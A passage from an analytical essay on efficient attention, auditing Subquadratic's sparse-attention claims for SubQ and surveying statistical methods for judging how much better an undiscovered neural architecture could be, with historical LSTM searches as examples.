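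Some recent work does try to reduce the growth rate. A commenter on the post asked why nobody uses vector search, which finds similar vectors without checking all of them. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) introduces a similar method, PISA. It arranges blocks in a pyramid, picks the most promising large ones, and searches for smaller ones only inside those. Because the number of candidates at each level is bounded, the work grows as N log N. PISA selects blocks more slowly than a full scan up to 16,000 tokens, but 2.9 times faster at 64,000 and almost ten times faster at 256,000. The speedup nearly doubles with each doubling of length, as it should if the growth rate has changed. PISA's language-modelling results, at three model sizes, are comparable to those of other sparse methods, but no published test shows that it keeps dense attention's quality in a frontier-sized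 model. If the summary of a large block doesn't reflect the one sentence that matters, the search will miss it, and the worst-case theorems imply that no fast method can avoid every such failure.

Closed models might already use something better. Another LessWrong post, *google seemingly solved efficient attention*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro does, but calls the argument speculative.

### Using a long input well

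More efficient attention has had surprisingly little effect, good or bad, on how well models use long inputs. In their comparison, Lai and colleagues break down the RULER score at 128,000 tokens by type of task.

| Task | Dense attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving several items | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Following a chain of variable assignments | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Answering questions about documents | 47.8 | 46.8 |
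| Identifying the most frequent words | 46.4 | 45.0 |

The type of attention changes each score by at most about 2 points, whereas scores differ by about 50 points between types of task. Models have nearly solved multi-item retrieval at this length, but not tasks that require combining information from the whole input, even with dense attention. Training probably matters more here than architecture, since the dense M2, a larger model trained on almost ten times as much text, scored 90 on finding the most common words.

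There is less evidence at a million tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of that length. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a way to make an existing hybrid model's dense attention layers sparse without training, which speeds up prefill about threefold at a million tokens. With this method, a model with 35 billion parameters kept nearly all its accuracy on a set of RULER tasks, but one with 4 billion lost accuracy when it had to pick the right item from many similar ones.

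### Can anyone test these ideas cheaply?

Cai (2026) argued in a post on X that long context is one of the few problems nobody can research at small scale, because limited compute and small datasets give "false signals about what actually works". MiniMax's experience with its early hybrids supports this, since small models showed no harm and the harm appeared only later. Small tests can also be too pessimistic. Anyone who had tried the training-free method only on the 4-billion-parameter model would have underrated it.

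Part of the difficulty comes from the length and type of test rather than the size of the model. The same sliding-window hybrid looked fine at 32,000 tokens but clearly worse at 128,000. Testing a small model at the right length on multi-step tasks would reveal some of these failures, provided the model can do the tasks at all.

FlashAttention, position interpolation and training-free sparse attention are counterexamples to Cai's claim. All three took little compute to confirm because they start from a trained model and try to preserve what it does, so their results can be checked against the original model's. A new kind of layer trained from scratch has no such reference. Lai and colleagues trained two 109-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 1.1×10²³ operations by the six-operations rule, not counting attention's comparisons. Together, the two models took about 13% as many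 operations as M2's pretraining.

Their conversion of an existing dense model needed much less, about 1.4×10²² operations for 400 billion tokens, or 0.8% of M2's pretraining. The control would be a dense model given the same further training. Sparse attention therefore comes close to a cheap breakthrough for a company that already has a dense model and serves inputs of 32,000 tokens or more, because it at least doubles efficiency for 1% to 2% of the cost of a large training run. The idea of attending to selected tokens had been published by about 2020, and most of the later expense went into making it fast on real chips and showing that it did no harm.

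## Testing a claimed breakthrough: Subquadratic's sparse attention

In May 2026 Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, launched SubQ, a language model that it said could read 12 million tokens using computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the input. According to launch coverage reprinted by SoylentNews, the company had raised $29 million and employed 11 researchers with PhDs. A technical report followed in June, and SubQ Savant, a product that accepts 4 million tokens, in December. If the claim is true, SubQ would be the best recent example of a cheap breakthrough, because a small company would have slowed the growth of attention's computation in a capable model, while the large developers have published only ways to reduce it by a constant factor.

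### The claimed mechanism

Subquadratic's method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), lets each token attend to a small set of earlier tokens chosen by content, as DeepSeek's and MiniMax's designs do. The company claims that SSA avoids the quadratic scan those designs use. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues state in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that SSA's selection, retrieval and attention steps are all linear in the input length.

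For that to be true, the selector must do roughly the same amount of work per query, however many keys there are. An index could achieve this by grouping similar keys in advance, much as Reformer did, so each query searches only a few groups. If SETH holds, any such selector must miss relevant tokens on some inputs, so its usefulness depends on how often it misses them in real documents.

Subquadratic has not disclosed how SSA selects tokens. Ramirez and colleagues call the mechanism "outside the scope of this report", and they don't name the open-weight model whose dense attention they replaced. The company hasn't released its own weights either. LMSYS (2026), by contrast, gives the scoring formula for QSA, a selector for Qwen models, and shows that each query still scans about one compressed key for every four tokens. Without a formula for SSA, outsiders have to judge it from its reported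 speed, operation counts and test scores.

### Do the numbers agree?

At launch, the company reported that SSA ran 7.2 times faster than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times faster at a million. Dense attention takes about 64 times as long when the input grows eightfold, so these figures imply that SSA took 8.8 times as long (64 × 7.2/52.2), which is close to linear scaling.

Appen, a company that evaluates AI models, got a similar result. In *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) report that SSA's time grew 7.95-fold over the same range on an Nvidia B200 chip. At a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, so SSA was 56.2 times as fast. If a quadratic scan had taken even a tenth of SSA's time at 128,000 tokens, the total would have grown almost 14-fold, so the timed code probably contains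 no large quadratic step.

In the technical report, SSA reduces attention's arithmetic by 8× at 128,000 tokens, and the reduction roughly doubles with each doubling of length, reaching 64.5× at a million. These figures are consistent with every token attending to about 8,192 earlier ones. Dense attention makes N²/2 comparisons and SSA would make 8,192N, which gives a ratio of N/16,384. (If the dense count includes comparisons that the causal mask discards, each token would attend to about 16,384 tokens instead.) At 12 million tokens this ratio is about 770×, which matches the report's figure of 0.13% of token pairs attended to at that length. Yet the report's abstract describes "nearly a 1,000x reduction", and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) repeats the claim.

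That exaggeration is minor compared with the treatment of selection. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's selection step takes 16.1 times as much compute as the attention it serves at a million tokens, and 190.4 times as much at 12 million. They then put SSA's advantage over a whole DeepSeek layer at 17.1× and 191.3×. These are the earlier ratios plus one, apart from rounding, because the calculation counts SSA's compute for attention but not for selection. Even a linear selector takes some compute, though it may not take much.

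Another table can't be right as labelled. It lists 252×10¹⁵ operations for a single dense attention layer at a million tokens, and elsewhere the report gives the running time of one such layer on an H100 as 54 seconds. The chip would then have performed 4.7×10¹⁵ operations a second, more than four times its peak speed. Appen counted 9.1×10¹⁵ operations for dense attention at that length, about 28 times fewer. The larger figure may be the total for many layers, in which case the ratio between dense and sparse attention would still hold.

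The speed-up is also surprisingly close to the reduction in arithmetic. Appen measured 62.8× fewer operations and a 56.2× speed-up, so SSA achieved about 90% of its theoretical speed-up on a real chip. MiniMax's sparse attention achieved only half of its theoretical speed-up in prefill, partly because choosing blocks takes time. Either Subquadratic has written unusually good low-level code, or the timings leave out some of the selection work. The baseline may also inflate the speed-up, since FlashAttention-2 was released in 2023, before the B200 existed.

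### From one layer to the whole model

SSA speeds up only attention, and the rest of each layer takes as long per token as before. The table applies SSA's claimed savings to the dense layer of width 8,192 considered at the start.

| Input length (tokens) | Saving in attention | Saving in the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 8× | 2× |
| 1,048,576 | 64.5× | 10× |
| 12,582,912 | 770× | 110× |

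A mixture-of-experts model would gain more. In MiniMax's model, cutting attention compute 64.5-fold would cut total compute at a million tokens by about 30×, compared with 19× for MiniMax's own method. At that length, SSA would be less than twice as efficient as a published design. Its advantage would become large only at several million tokens, because MiniMax's saving can never exceed 32×.

These limits make one of Subquadratic's cost comparisons hard to attribute to SSA alone. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports the company's claim that a long-context test cost about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model and $8 on SubQ, a 325-fold difference. Anthropic's models accept at most about a million tokens. At that length, SSA might explain a factor of 10 to 30. The rest would have to come from other differences, such as a smaller model or lower profit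 margins.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the first timings for a whole model. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token after a million-token input and 45.00 seconds after 4 million, a 4.4-fold increase. With MiniMax's design, the arithmetic would increase about 11-fold over that range, because the scan alone would grow 16-fold. Savant's slower growth is the best public evidence that SSA avoids the usual scan. But the company may use more chips for longer inputs, which would hide faster growth in the arithmetic.

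In the announcement, Subquadratic also claims that Savant's compute per token is "always the same". A chart on the product page, *SubQ Savant*, doesn't quite match that claim. It shows savings of 72× at 512,000 tokens, 114× at 1 million, 266× at 2 million and 575× at 4 million. With constant compute per token, the savings would be about 144× at 1 million tokens and 288× at 2 million. The chart therefore implies that Savant uses about a quarter more compute per token at 1 million tokens than at 4 million. The company doesn't explain the difference, but a hidden quadratic step would cause the opposite pattern, with the savings levelling off at long lengths.

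### What Appen tested

*Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) discloses that Subquadratic engaged Appen to run the tests. This is normal for such work, but it means Subquadratic had a say in what Appen tested. Appen's account of its access is also incomplete. The May write-up lists only API endpoints and login keys, yet it includes operation counts from a profiler, which nobody can run on a remote model through an API. Appen must have had some other access to the attention code or relied on measurements that Subquadratic supplied.

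| Test | Input length (tokens) | Score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 128,000 | 95.6% | May model | Appen |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000 to 1 million | 86.2% | May model | Appen |
| RULER | 128,000 | 99.1% | SubQ 1.1 Small | Subquadratic |
| Single needle | 1 and 2 million | 100% | SubQ 1.1 Small | Appen |
| Single needle | 6 and 12 million | 98% | "Nano" variant | Appen |
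| RULER | 4 million | 92.6% | Savant | Subquadratic |

The technical report attributes the results at 6 and 12 million tokens to SubQ 1.1 Small, but Appen's page says they came from the nano variant. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported that Appen had tested nothing beyond 2 million tokens. That seems to be true of SubQ 1.1 Small itself.

### How hard were the tests?

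The 12-million-token result comes from the easiest test in the table, in which the model must find one statement, labelled with a long random identifier, in unrelated text. Chroma, a database company, points out that such tests typically measure direct word matching. The question contains the same identifier as the statement, and nothing else in the text resembles it, so the statement is very easy for a selector to find.

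The result still shows that SSA finds the needle by its content, because a random choice of 8,192 tokens from 12 million would include any particular token less than 0.1% of the time. However, Appen ran only 50 samples at each length. With 49 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. That interval includes the 92.1% the company reported at launch, so the June result doesn't establish an improvement.

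A needle is harder to find when the text contains similar ones. In Appen's May tests, the model scored 96%, 83% and 68% on RULER's three multi-key tasks, which add more and more competing keys. SubQ 1.1 Small must have done much better, because its average of 99.12% over 13 tasks is only possible if it scored at least about 88% on each. But both models were tested on RULER at 128,000 tokens, where a budget of 8,192 tokens covers 12.5% of all pairs, almost a hundred times the share at 12 million. A selector that rarely leaves out anything important at 128,000 tokens could leave out a lot at 12 million.

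The company also cites good results in science and programming, such as 85.4% on GPQA Diamond and 89.7% on LiveCodeBench with four attempts per problem. These results are even weaker evidence about SSA, because when a question and its answer fit within the selector's budget, sparse attention can attend to every token, as dense attention would. The scores mainly show that the conversion and further training didn't ruin the original model.

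MRCR, which hides several similar items in a long text, was the hardest retrieval test at a million tokens, but SubQ's reported scores on it conflict. Launch coverage gave a score of 83, nine points above GPT-5.5. LLMReference's *SubQ 1M-Preview* lists 65.9% as the company's own figure, and Appen measured 86.2%. The scores may differ because they come from different versions of the model or the test. The June report omits the MRCR score. Ramirez and colleagues explain that versions with higher MRCR scores were often worse at reading code and contracts, and that RULER tracked those abilities better. This is a reasonable way to choose between versions, but it left the June evidence without a difficult test at a million tokens.

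Savant's RULER score at 4 million tokens partly fills that gap, but the company's announcement doesn't break down the average by task. At 92.6%, Savant lost a total of 96 points over 13 tasks, which could be small losses on every task or almost complete failure on one. On ordinary benchmarks, by the company's figures, Savant scored 84.5% at reasoning over several documents, slightly above Claude Sonnet 5.5's 82.2%, but trailed it on financial work, at 52.2% against 64.8%. The product page also quotes a customer, CRED, as saying that Savant matched frontier models on financial filings at a twentieth of the cost, though a testimonial is no substitute for an independent test.

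### The critics and the company's replies

The launch divided engineers. One wrote on X that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company whose technology didn't work. The Next Web thought Appen's results supported much of the claim. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more cautious, telling reporters that the company may have built "something real and useful" but that the public evidence didn't yet show it had solved the quadratic bottleneck. His judgement fits the June evidence well, since nobody had yet published timings for the whole model.

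Critics also complained that Subquadratic had modified an existing model while claiming to reinvent how language models work. That affects how much credit the company deserves, but has little to do with how efficient SSA is. If SSA works in a converted model, developers can adopt it without paying to train a new one. By the company's account, the conversion still took about a trillion tokens of further training and more than a hundred experiments.

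Co-founder Alex Whedon has called the way SSA picks tokens the "secret sauce", which explains the company's silence about it. Savant accepts 4 million tokens, although the company launched with 12 million. In Dotson (2026), *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, Whedon explains that he wanted customers to get used to the larger window first. There may also be a technical reason, because Ramirez and colleagues ran into numerical problems above about 8 million tokens.

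The launch coverage cited Magic.dev as a discouraging precedent. The company announced a model with a 100-million-token context window in 2024, claimed a thousandfold gain in efficiency and raised more than $500 million, but by early 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone outside the company used the model. Subquadratic has already gone further, since anyone can buy access to Savant.

### Results that would settle the claim

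Testing the claim about compute requires timing the whole model, including selection, on a fixed number of chips. If the claim is true, going from 2 to 4 million tokens should double the time to the first token. If the time comes closer to quadrupling, the model has a quadratic step. Outsiders can't run this test through an API, because they can't see how many chips the company uses, but Appen could run it with access to the company's servers.

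Testing the claim about quality requires a controlled comparison, in which Subquadratic would convert one copy of the original model to SSA, keep dense attention in another, and give both the same further training. MiniMax published this kind of comparison for its own design, whereas Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their training recipe on a different architecture. Training a dense copy at a million tokens would be expensive, but the comparison could be run at 262,000 tokens, which the original model already accepts and which is long enough for a selector to leave out most of the input.

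Outsiders can test the selector fairly cheaply. Savant costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so a thousand prompts of 4 million tokens would cost about $400. Each question could depend on several passages that share no distinctive words with it, and the prompt could surround them with nearly identical passages. A tester would ask every question twice, once with the full prompt and once with a 100,000-token extract that contains the relevant passages. Similar accuracy on both would be strong evidence that the selector works at that length. If accuracy fell sharply on the full prompt, Savant might still be cheap to run, but it wouldn't be a replacement for dense attention.

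## Estimating the best architecture from a limited search

A successful test of SubQ would show that one design beats the current ones, but not how much better the best possible design would be. Researchers can estimate that only from the scores of designs they have tried. Several statistical methods can help, and each relies on an assumption about the untried designs.

### How much a longer search should add

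Suppose a researcher tries n designs at random and keeps the best. If the chance that one design scores v or less is F(v), the chance that all n do is F(v)^n. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this to calculate the expected best score from a search that someone has already run. With B trials sorted from worst to best, the estimate is

expected best of n = Σ v_i · [(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n]

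where v_i is the i-th score. With B = 50 and n = 10, the top score has a weight of 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, and the lower scores share the rest.

Dodge and colleagues applied the formula to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a researcher chooses before training, but it works the same way for designs. Their results show that which model does best can depend on the number of trials. They ran 50 trials each of two classifiers on film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected accuracy in searches of fewer than 10 trials, and a convolutional network did better in longer searches.

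*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. The formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. At n = 50, the best of the 50 trials therefore gets a weight of only 64%. Averaging the best result over every set of n different trials removes the bias.

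Dodge and colleagues make no claim about searches longer than the one already run. To estimate what a longer search would find, a researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution of gains across designs. The table is based on three assumptions: the logarithm of each design's compute-equivalent gain follows a normal distribution, the average design is as efficient as the current one, and the standard deviation is 0.2. About two-thirds of designs would then have gains between 0.82× and 1.22×.

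| Designs tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Corresponding gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.36× |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.65× |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.91× |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.16× |

Each tenfold increase in the number of designs tried improves the best result by less than the one before. To beat the best of 1,000 designs by one standard deviation, a researcher would have to try about 50 times as many.

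The forecast depends on the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the best of 10,000 designs would give only a 1.47× gain, but if it were 0.4, the best of 100 would give 2.7×. A search of moderate length can estimate the standard deviation fairly well, but it provides little information about the far tail, where a breakthrough would be. If the tail were exponential, every tenfold increase in the number of designs tested would add the same amount to the logarithm of the gain, and long searches would yield much larger gains.

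### Estimating the limit from the top scores

A normal distribution has no upper limit, but a given search space has a best achievable loss. Extreme-value methods estimate that limit from the pattern of the top scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, developed a version for hyperparameters. Near the best settings, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. Settings within a small margin δ of the best loss therefore lie within a distance proportional to √δ, and in γ dimensions the volume of that region is proportional to δ^(γ/2). Among random trials in this region, the share with a loss of y or less is

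F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here α is the best possible loss, β is the loss at which the pattern begins, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number a researcher varies. Differences between random seeds add normally distributed noise.

Lourie, He and Cho trained 1,024 models on each of three tasks, and the formula described the best 34% to 57% of the results well. They then used only 48 runs to try to predict how a longer search would go. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives a method that assumes nothing about the distribution, but its confidence bands became useless after 8 trials. The bands from the fitted formula were much tighter and stayed informative beyond 48 trials.

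Estimating the limit itself is harder. Suppose 20 trials fall in the region where the formula holds, which begins at 2.07 nats, and the best scores 1.97, about the same as Chinchilla. Twenty random trials have a 5% chance of all missing the best 13.9% of the region, because 0.861^20 is 0.05. If γ is known and there is no noise, this gives a 95% lower bound on α. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to convert the remaining improvement into compute.

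| Effective hyperparameters, γ | Lowest plausible best loss (nats) | Gain that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.968 | 1.1× |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.9× |
| 3 | 1.933 | 4.5× |
| 4 | 1.911 | 15× |

The same scores are consistent with almost no room for improvement or with a 15-fold gain, depending on γ. Twenty trials are too few to estimate γ well. Even if α were known, the estimate of γ would have a standard error of 22%, so a true value of 3 could be estimated as 2 or 4.

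The number of trials needed also depends heavily on γ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without noise, the expected gap between the best of M trials and the limit shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). If a search with two effective hyperparameters (γ = 2) needs 100 trials to get within a certain distance of the limit, a search with one needs about 14 and a search with three needs about 858.

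A more basic problem for architecture is that the formula relies on small changes in design causing small changes in performance. This is true of a learning rate, where a slight error raises the loss slightly. But there is no small step from a recurrent network to attention, so fitting the formula to the scores of recurrent networks estimates only how well the best recurrent network would score.

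### Can small models identify the better design?

Lourie and colleagues (2026) also tested how much tuning a small experiment needs by training models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They could not fit a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 random settings per size. The law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

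These results weaken the view that large gains appear only at scale. A new design may lose in a small test because its developers tried a dozen settings when it needed hundreds. Since larger models are less sensitive to bad settings, the design's advantage might then seem to emerge with size. The extra tuning is practical because small models take little compute to train. By the paper's count, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

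Lourie and colleagues tried this approach on the question of whether to normalise before or after each part of the transformer layer, which took the field nearly three years to settle. They trained models of three sizes, using 128 settings per size for normalising before and up to 512 for normalising after, which is harder to tune. Together, the runs used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model. Normalising before was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested, which agrees with the field's eventual choice.

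However, the researchers couldn't tell from the experiment which design has the lower irreducible loss. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, they projected that normalising afterwards would win at sizes far beyond those tested. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, normalising first stayed ahead. They also fitted the same law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes, and the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. With more than a thousand small runs, they could choose between two known designs but couldn't measure how close either was to the best.

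### The winner is partly lucky

The top score in a search also usually overstates how good that design is, because the score is partly due to luck. If all the designs are equally good, the best score will be about 1.9 noise standard deviations above their average with 20 designs and about 3.2 with 1,000.

Lourie, He and Cho measured this kind of noise by retraining eight configurations of ResNet18, a small image classifier, 128 times each. Among the better configurations, the error rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. The best of 20 equally good configurations would therefore look about 0.22 points better than average. In the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the noise was 0.21 points, so the best of 20 equally good designs would look about 0.4 points better than average. Several of the apparent improvements in that comparison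 are only slightly larger.

When designs do differ, part of the winner's measured lead is real. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ, a design's true lead over the average is expected to be τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its measured lead. When τ = σ, half of the measured lead is expected to be luck. Judging the winner only on new runs removes this bias, but a better design may have been unlucky in the search, so it's safer to retrain the top few.

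Readers often can't correct for luck because they don't know how many designs the researcher tried. A gain of two standard deviations is moderately good evidence if it comes from the only design tested, but almost no evidence if it comes from the best of 20.

### When no small change helps

Instead of looking for the best design, a researcher can test whether the current one is easy to improve. If a proportion p of possible changes would help, the chance that none of n randomly chosen changes does is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

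p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 changes helps, as many as 14% of such changes might still help. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) describes the same arithmetic as the "rule of 59", which says that the best of 59 random samples has at least a 95% chance of being in the top 5%. The rule holds for any distribution of scores, but it concerns only rank, so the designs in the top 5% could be barely better than the rest, or one of them could be ten times as efficient.

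Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, ran a careful test of this kind. They compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tried 200 random settings for each design on each task. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time. They compared the best tenth of the runs so that bad settings wouldn't decide the result. None of the eight changes significantly improved the LSTM, and two made it significantly worse on all three tasks.

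With eight failures, the upper limit on the proportion of helpful changes is 31%. That would be weak evidence even if the changes had been a random sample, which they weren't. Six of them removed something from the LSTM, so the study is better evidence that most of the LSTM's parts were useful than that no better parts could be found.

The formula also assumes that the test detects every helpful change. If noise hides half of them, then after 20 failures up to 28% of changes could still be helpful, instead of 14%. Zhao and colleagues found one clear success among 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters, which is consistent with a share of up to 23%.

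Testing changes one at a time can also miss improvements that require several changes together, and twenty changes form 190 possible pairs. For example, removing the recurrent part from a network with attention removes its main source of information about word order, so "Attention Is All You Need" had to add position information at the same time. Someone who tested only the removal could have concluded that recurrence was essential.

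### Estimating how many ideas remain

The overlap between two independent searches gives an estimate of how many useful changes remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 12 useful changes, another finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's changes, so it probably found about half of all the useful ones. The estimated total is

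12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the teams have found 16 different changes, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small, and an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25.

The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Suppose there are 100 useful changes, of which 20 are obvious variations on the current layer and 80 would never occur to either team. If each team has a 55% chance of finding each obvious change, it will find 11 on average, and the two teams will have about 6 in common. The estimated total is again 20, although the true total is 100.

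Architecture researchers probably think alike because they read the same papers and start from the same layer. For example, kaiokendev and researchers at Meta published position interpolation in the same month. This could mean that few good ideas remained for extending context windows, or only that both had noticed the same obvious weakness.

The error can also go the other way. Once a change is published, other teams have little reason to announce it as their own discovery, so the published overlap is smaller than it would be if teams worked in isolation. Comparing the secret methods of competing companies would avoid that problem, but outsiders can't see them. The method therefore gives little more than a rough minimum, and only for the kinds of ideas that researchers already look for.

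### When to stop searching

A company doesn't need to know the best possible design to decide whether to continue searching. It needs to know whether the next test is worth its cost. Bayesian optimisation provides a way to calculate this. It uses a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried design, μ, and the standard deviation of that prediction, s. If b is the best score so far and higher is better, the expected improvement from one more test is

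s · [φ(z) + z · Φ(z)], with z = (μ − b)/s

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

In the earlier example, a training run costs $100 million and a test costs $100,000. Suppose the model predicts that a new design will cost 10% more to train than the best one found so far, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The test is still worthwhile. The company would use the new design only if it turned out to be better, so the expected improvement is 0.83% of the cost of the run, or about $830,000. If the model predicted that the design would cost 20% more, with the same standard deviation, the expected improvement would be about $85,000, which is less than the cost of the test. The company should stop testing once this is true of every remaining candidate.

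*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) develops a stopping rule of this type for searches in which tests have different costs. With either of two common methods for choosing the next test, the rule has a proven upper limit on the expected sum of search costs and the shortfall from the best design. In experiments, these pairings usually matched or beat the alternatives. But the shortfall is measured against the best design in the search space, so the guarantee doesn't cover designs outside it.

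A stopping rule also depends on the model's estimated uncertainty. In the example where the company should stop, doubling the standard deviation to 20 points raises the value of the test from $85,000 to $1.7 million. Even a 1-in-500 chance of halving the cost of the run is worth $100,000, which alone covers the cost of the test. Under the normal model with a standard deviation of 10 points, that chance is about one in a trillion. Whether to stop therefore depends mainly on the probability of rare, large gains, and the earlier tests provide almost no evidence about that probability.

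### Automated search and random search

For several years after 2016, researchers hoped that computers could search for architectures better than people could. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a controller that generated new designs, including a recurrent cell to replace the LSTM's. The first searches trained every candidate fully and took thousands of GPU-days. Later ones trained one set of parameters shared by all candidates, which reduced the compute for a search to about that of training one network.

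Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much the clever search algorithms contributed. Their baseline chose designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. They compared it with ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard tests, one with a small collection of English text and one with images. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both.

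| Test | Random search | ENAS |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (text), perplexity | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images), error rate | 2.85% | 2.89% |

DARTS, another leading method, still did better than this baseline. But when Li and Talwalkar combined random choice with shared parameters, they got the best result any architecture search had achieved on the text test and a result comparable to DARTS's on the images.

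They also examined 12 papers that introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best design found, apparently from a single search. Some of the reported gains may therefore have been due to luck, though nobody can tell how much without repeating the searches.

When random search does as well as a sophisticated algorithm, the algorithm may be poor, or many designs in the space may be about equally good. NAS-Bench-101 helps to separate these explanations. It trained every design in a small space, so the best one is known and researchers can measure exactly how far each search falls short. This measurement is impossible in a space too large to test completely, and even in NAS-Bench-101 the best design is only the best of those it included.

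A search space can also be very large without being varied. The DARTS space for text contains recurrent cells with eight steps, each applying one of four simple functions. If every step takes its input from one earlier step, there are 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. But all of them process one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. The more recent random search in *Small-Scale Experiments* varies the number of layers and attention heads as well as the training settings, but every model in it is a transformer.

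### The searches that missed the transformer

In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) asked whether the LSTM was optimal or much better designs existed. People now ask the same question about the transformer, which was introduced two years after the paper. Their search kept a list of the 100 best designs found so far, starting with only the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative. It repeatedly altered a design from the list, for example by replacing a function, removing a step or combining two intermediate results, and tested the new version.

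They evaluated more than 10,000 designs. Each first had to memorise a sequence of five symbols, and about 1,000 passed. They tested these on harder tasks, with an average of 220 hyperparameter settings each, or about 230,000 configurations in total. The table compares the most successful new design, MUT1, with the existing ones. The language models in the last column have 20 million parameters and use dropout.

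| Design | Arithmetic, accuracy | Synthetic XML, accuracy | English text, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1 | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

MUT1 did slightly better than the older designs on arithmetic and XML but much worse than the LSTM at predicting English. The search had left out dropout because the models that needed it took too much computation to test, so it selected designs under conditions that didn't match their eventual use. The most useful result came from a much simpler change, starting the LSTM's forget gate with a bias of 1 so that it retains more of its memory early in training. This brought the LSTM close to the GRU or ahead of it. Other researchers had recommended this in 2000, but many LSTM users didn't know about it.

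Jozefowicz and colleagues found no design that consistently beat both the LSTM and the GRU. Their best designs all closely resembled the GRU, and they thought a much longer search would have found more variety. Even so, they concluded that much better architectures, if any existed, were "not trivial to find".

The methods described above would have supported that conclusion. If 1,000 well-tuned designs contain no consistent winner, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of winners is 0.3%. A search ten times as large would have seemed unlikely to bring much further improvement, and a stopping rule based on the results so far would probably have ended the search. Greff and colleagues, working at the same time, had also failed to improve on the LSTM, and agreement between two independent teams would normally make the result more convincing.

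Then the transformer appeared in 2017 and easily beat the LSTM. A search of the same kind could not have found it, even with ten million designs instead of ten thousand. Every design Jozefowicz and colleagues considered calculated its new state from only the previous state and the current token. None of their alterations could connect a token directly to all the earlier ones, and their only way to multiply two intermediate vectors was element by element, so no design could compare a query with a key.

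Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs, but a search for a better recurrent cell can't show that a model would work better without recurrence.

Most transformer variants have failed in tests since 2021, but this is likewise weak evidence about designs that differ from the transformer as much as the transformer differed from the LSTM. Researchers have explored more widely than they had in 2015, including modern recurrent layers and networks without attention, so a better design would have to lie outside a larger set. Nobody can use the scores of designs already tried to estimate the chance that such a design exists.

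## What open competitions and automated search still find

The 2015 searches for a better LSTM ended when the researchers published their results. An open competition can run for years, and its list of records shows how much each new idea adds. Since 2025, AI agents that write code and run their own experiments have also taken part, so trying an idea takes far less human effort.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

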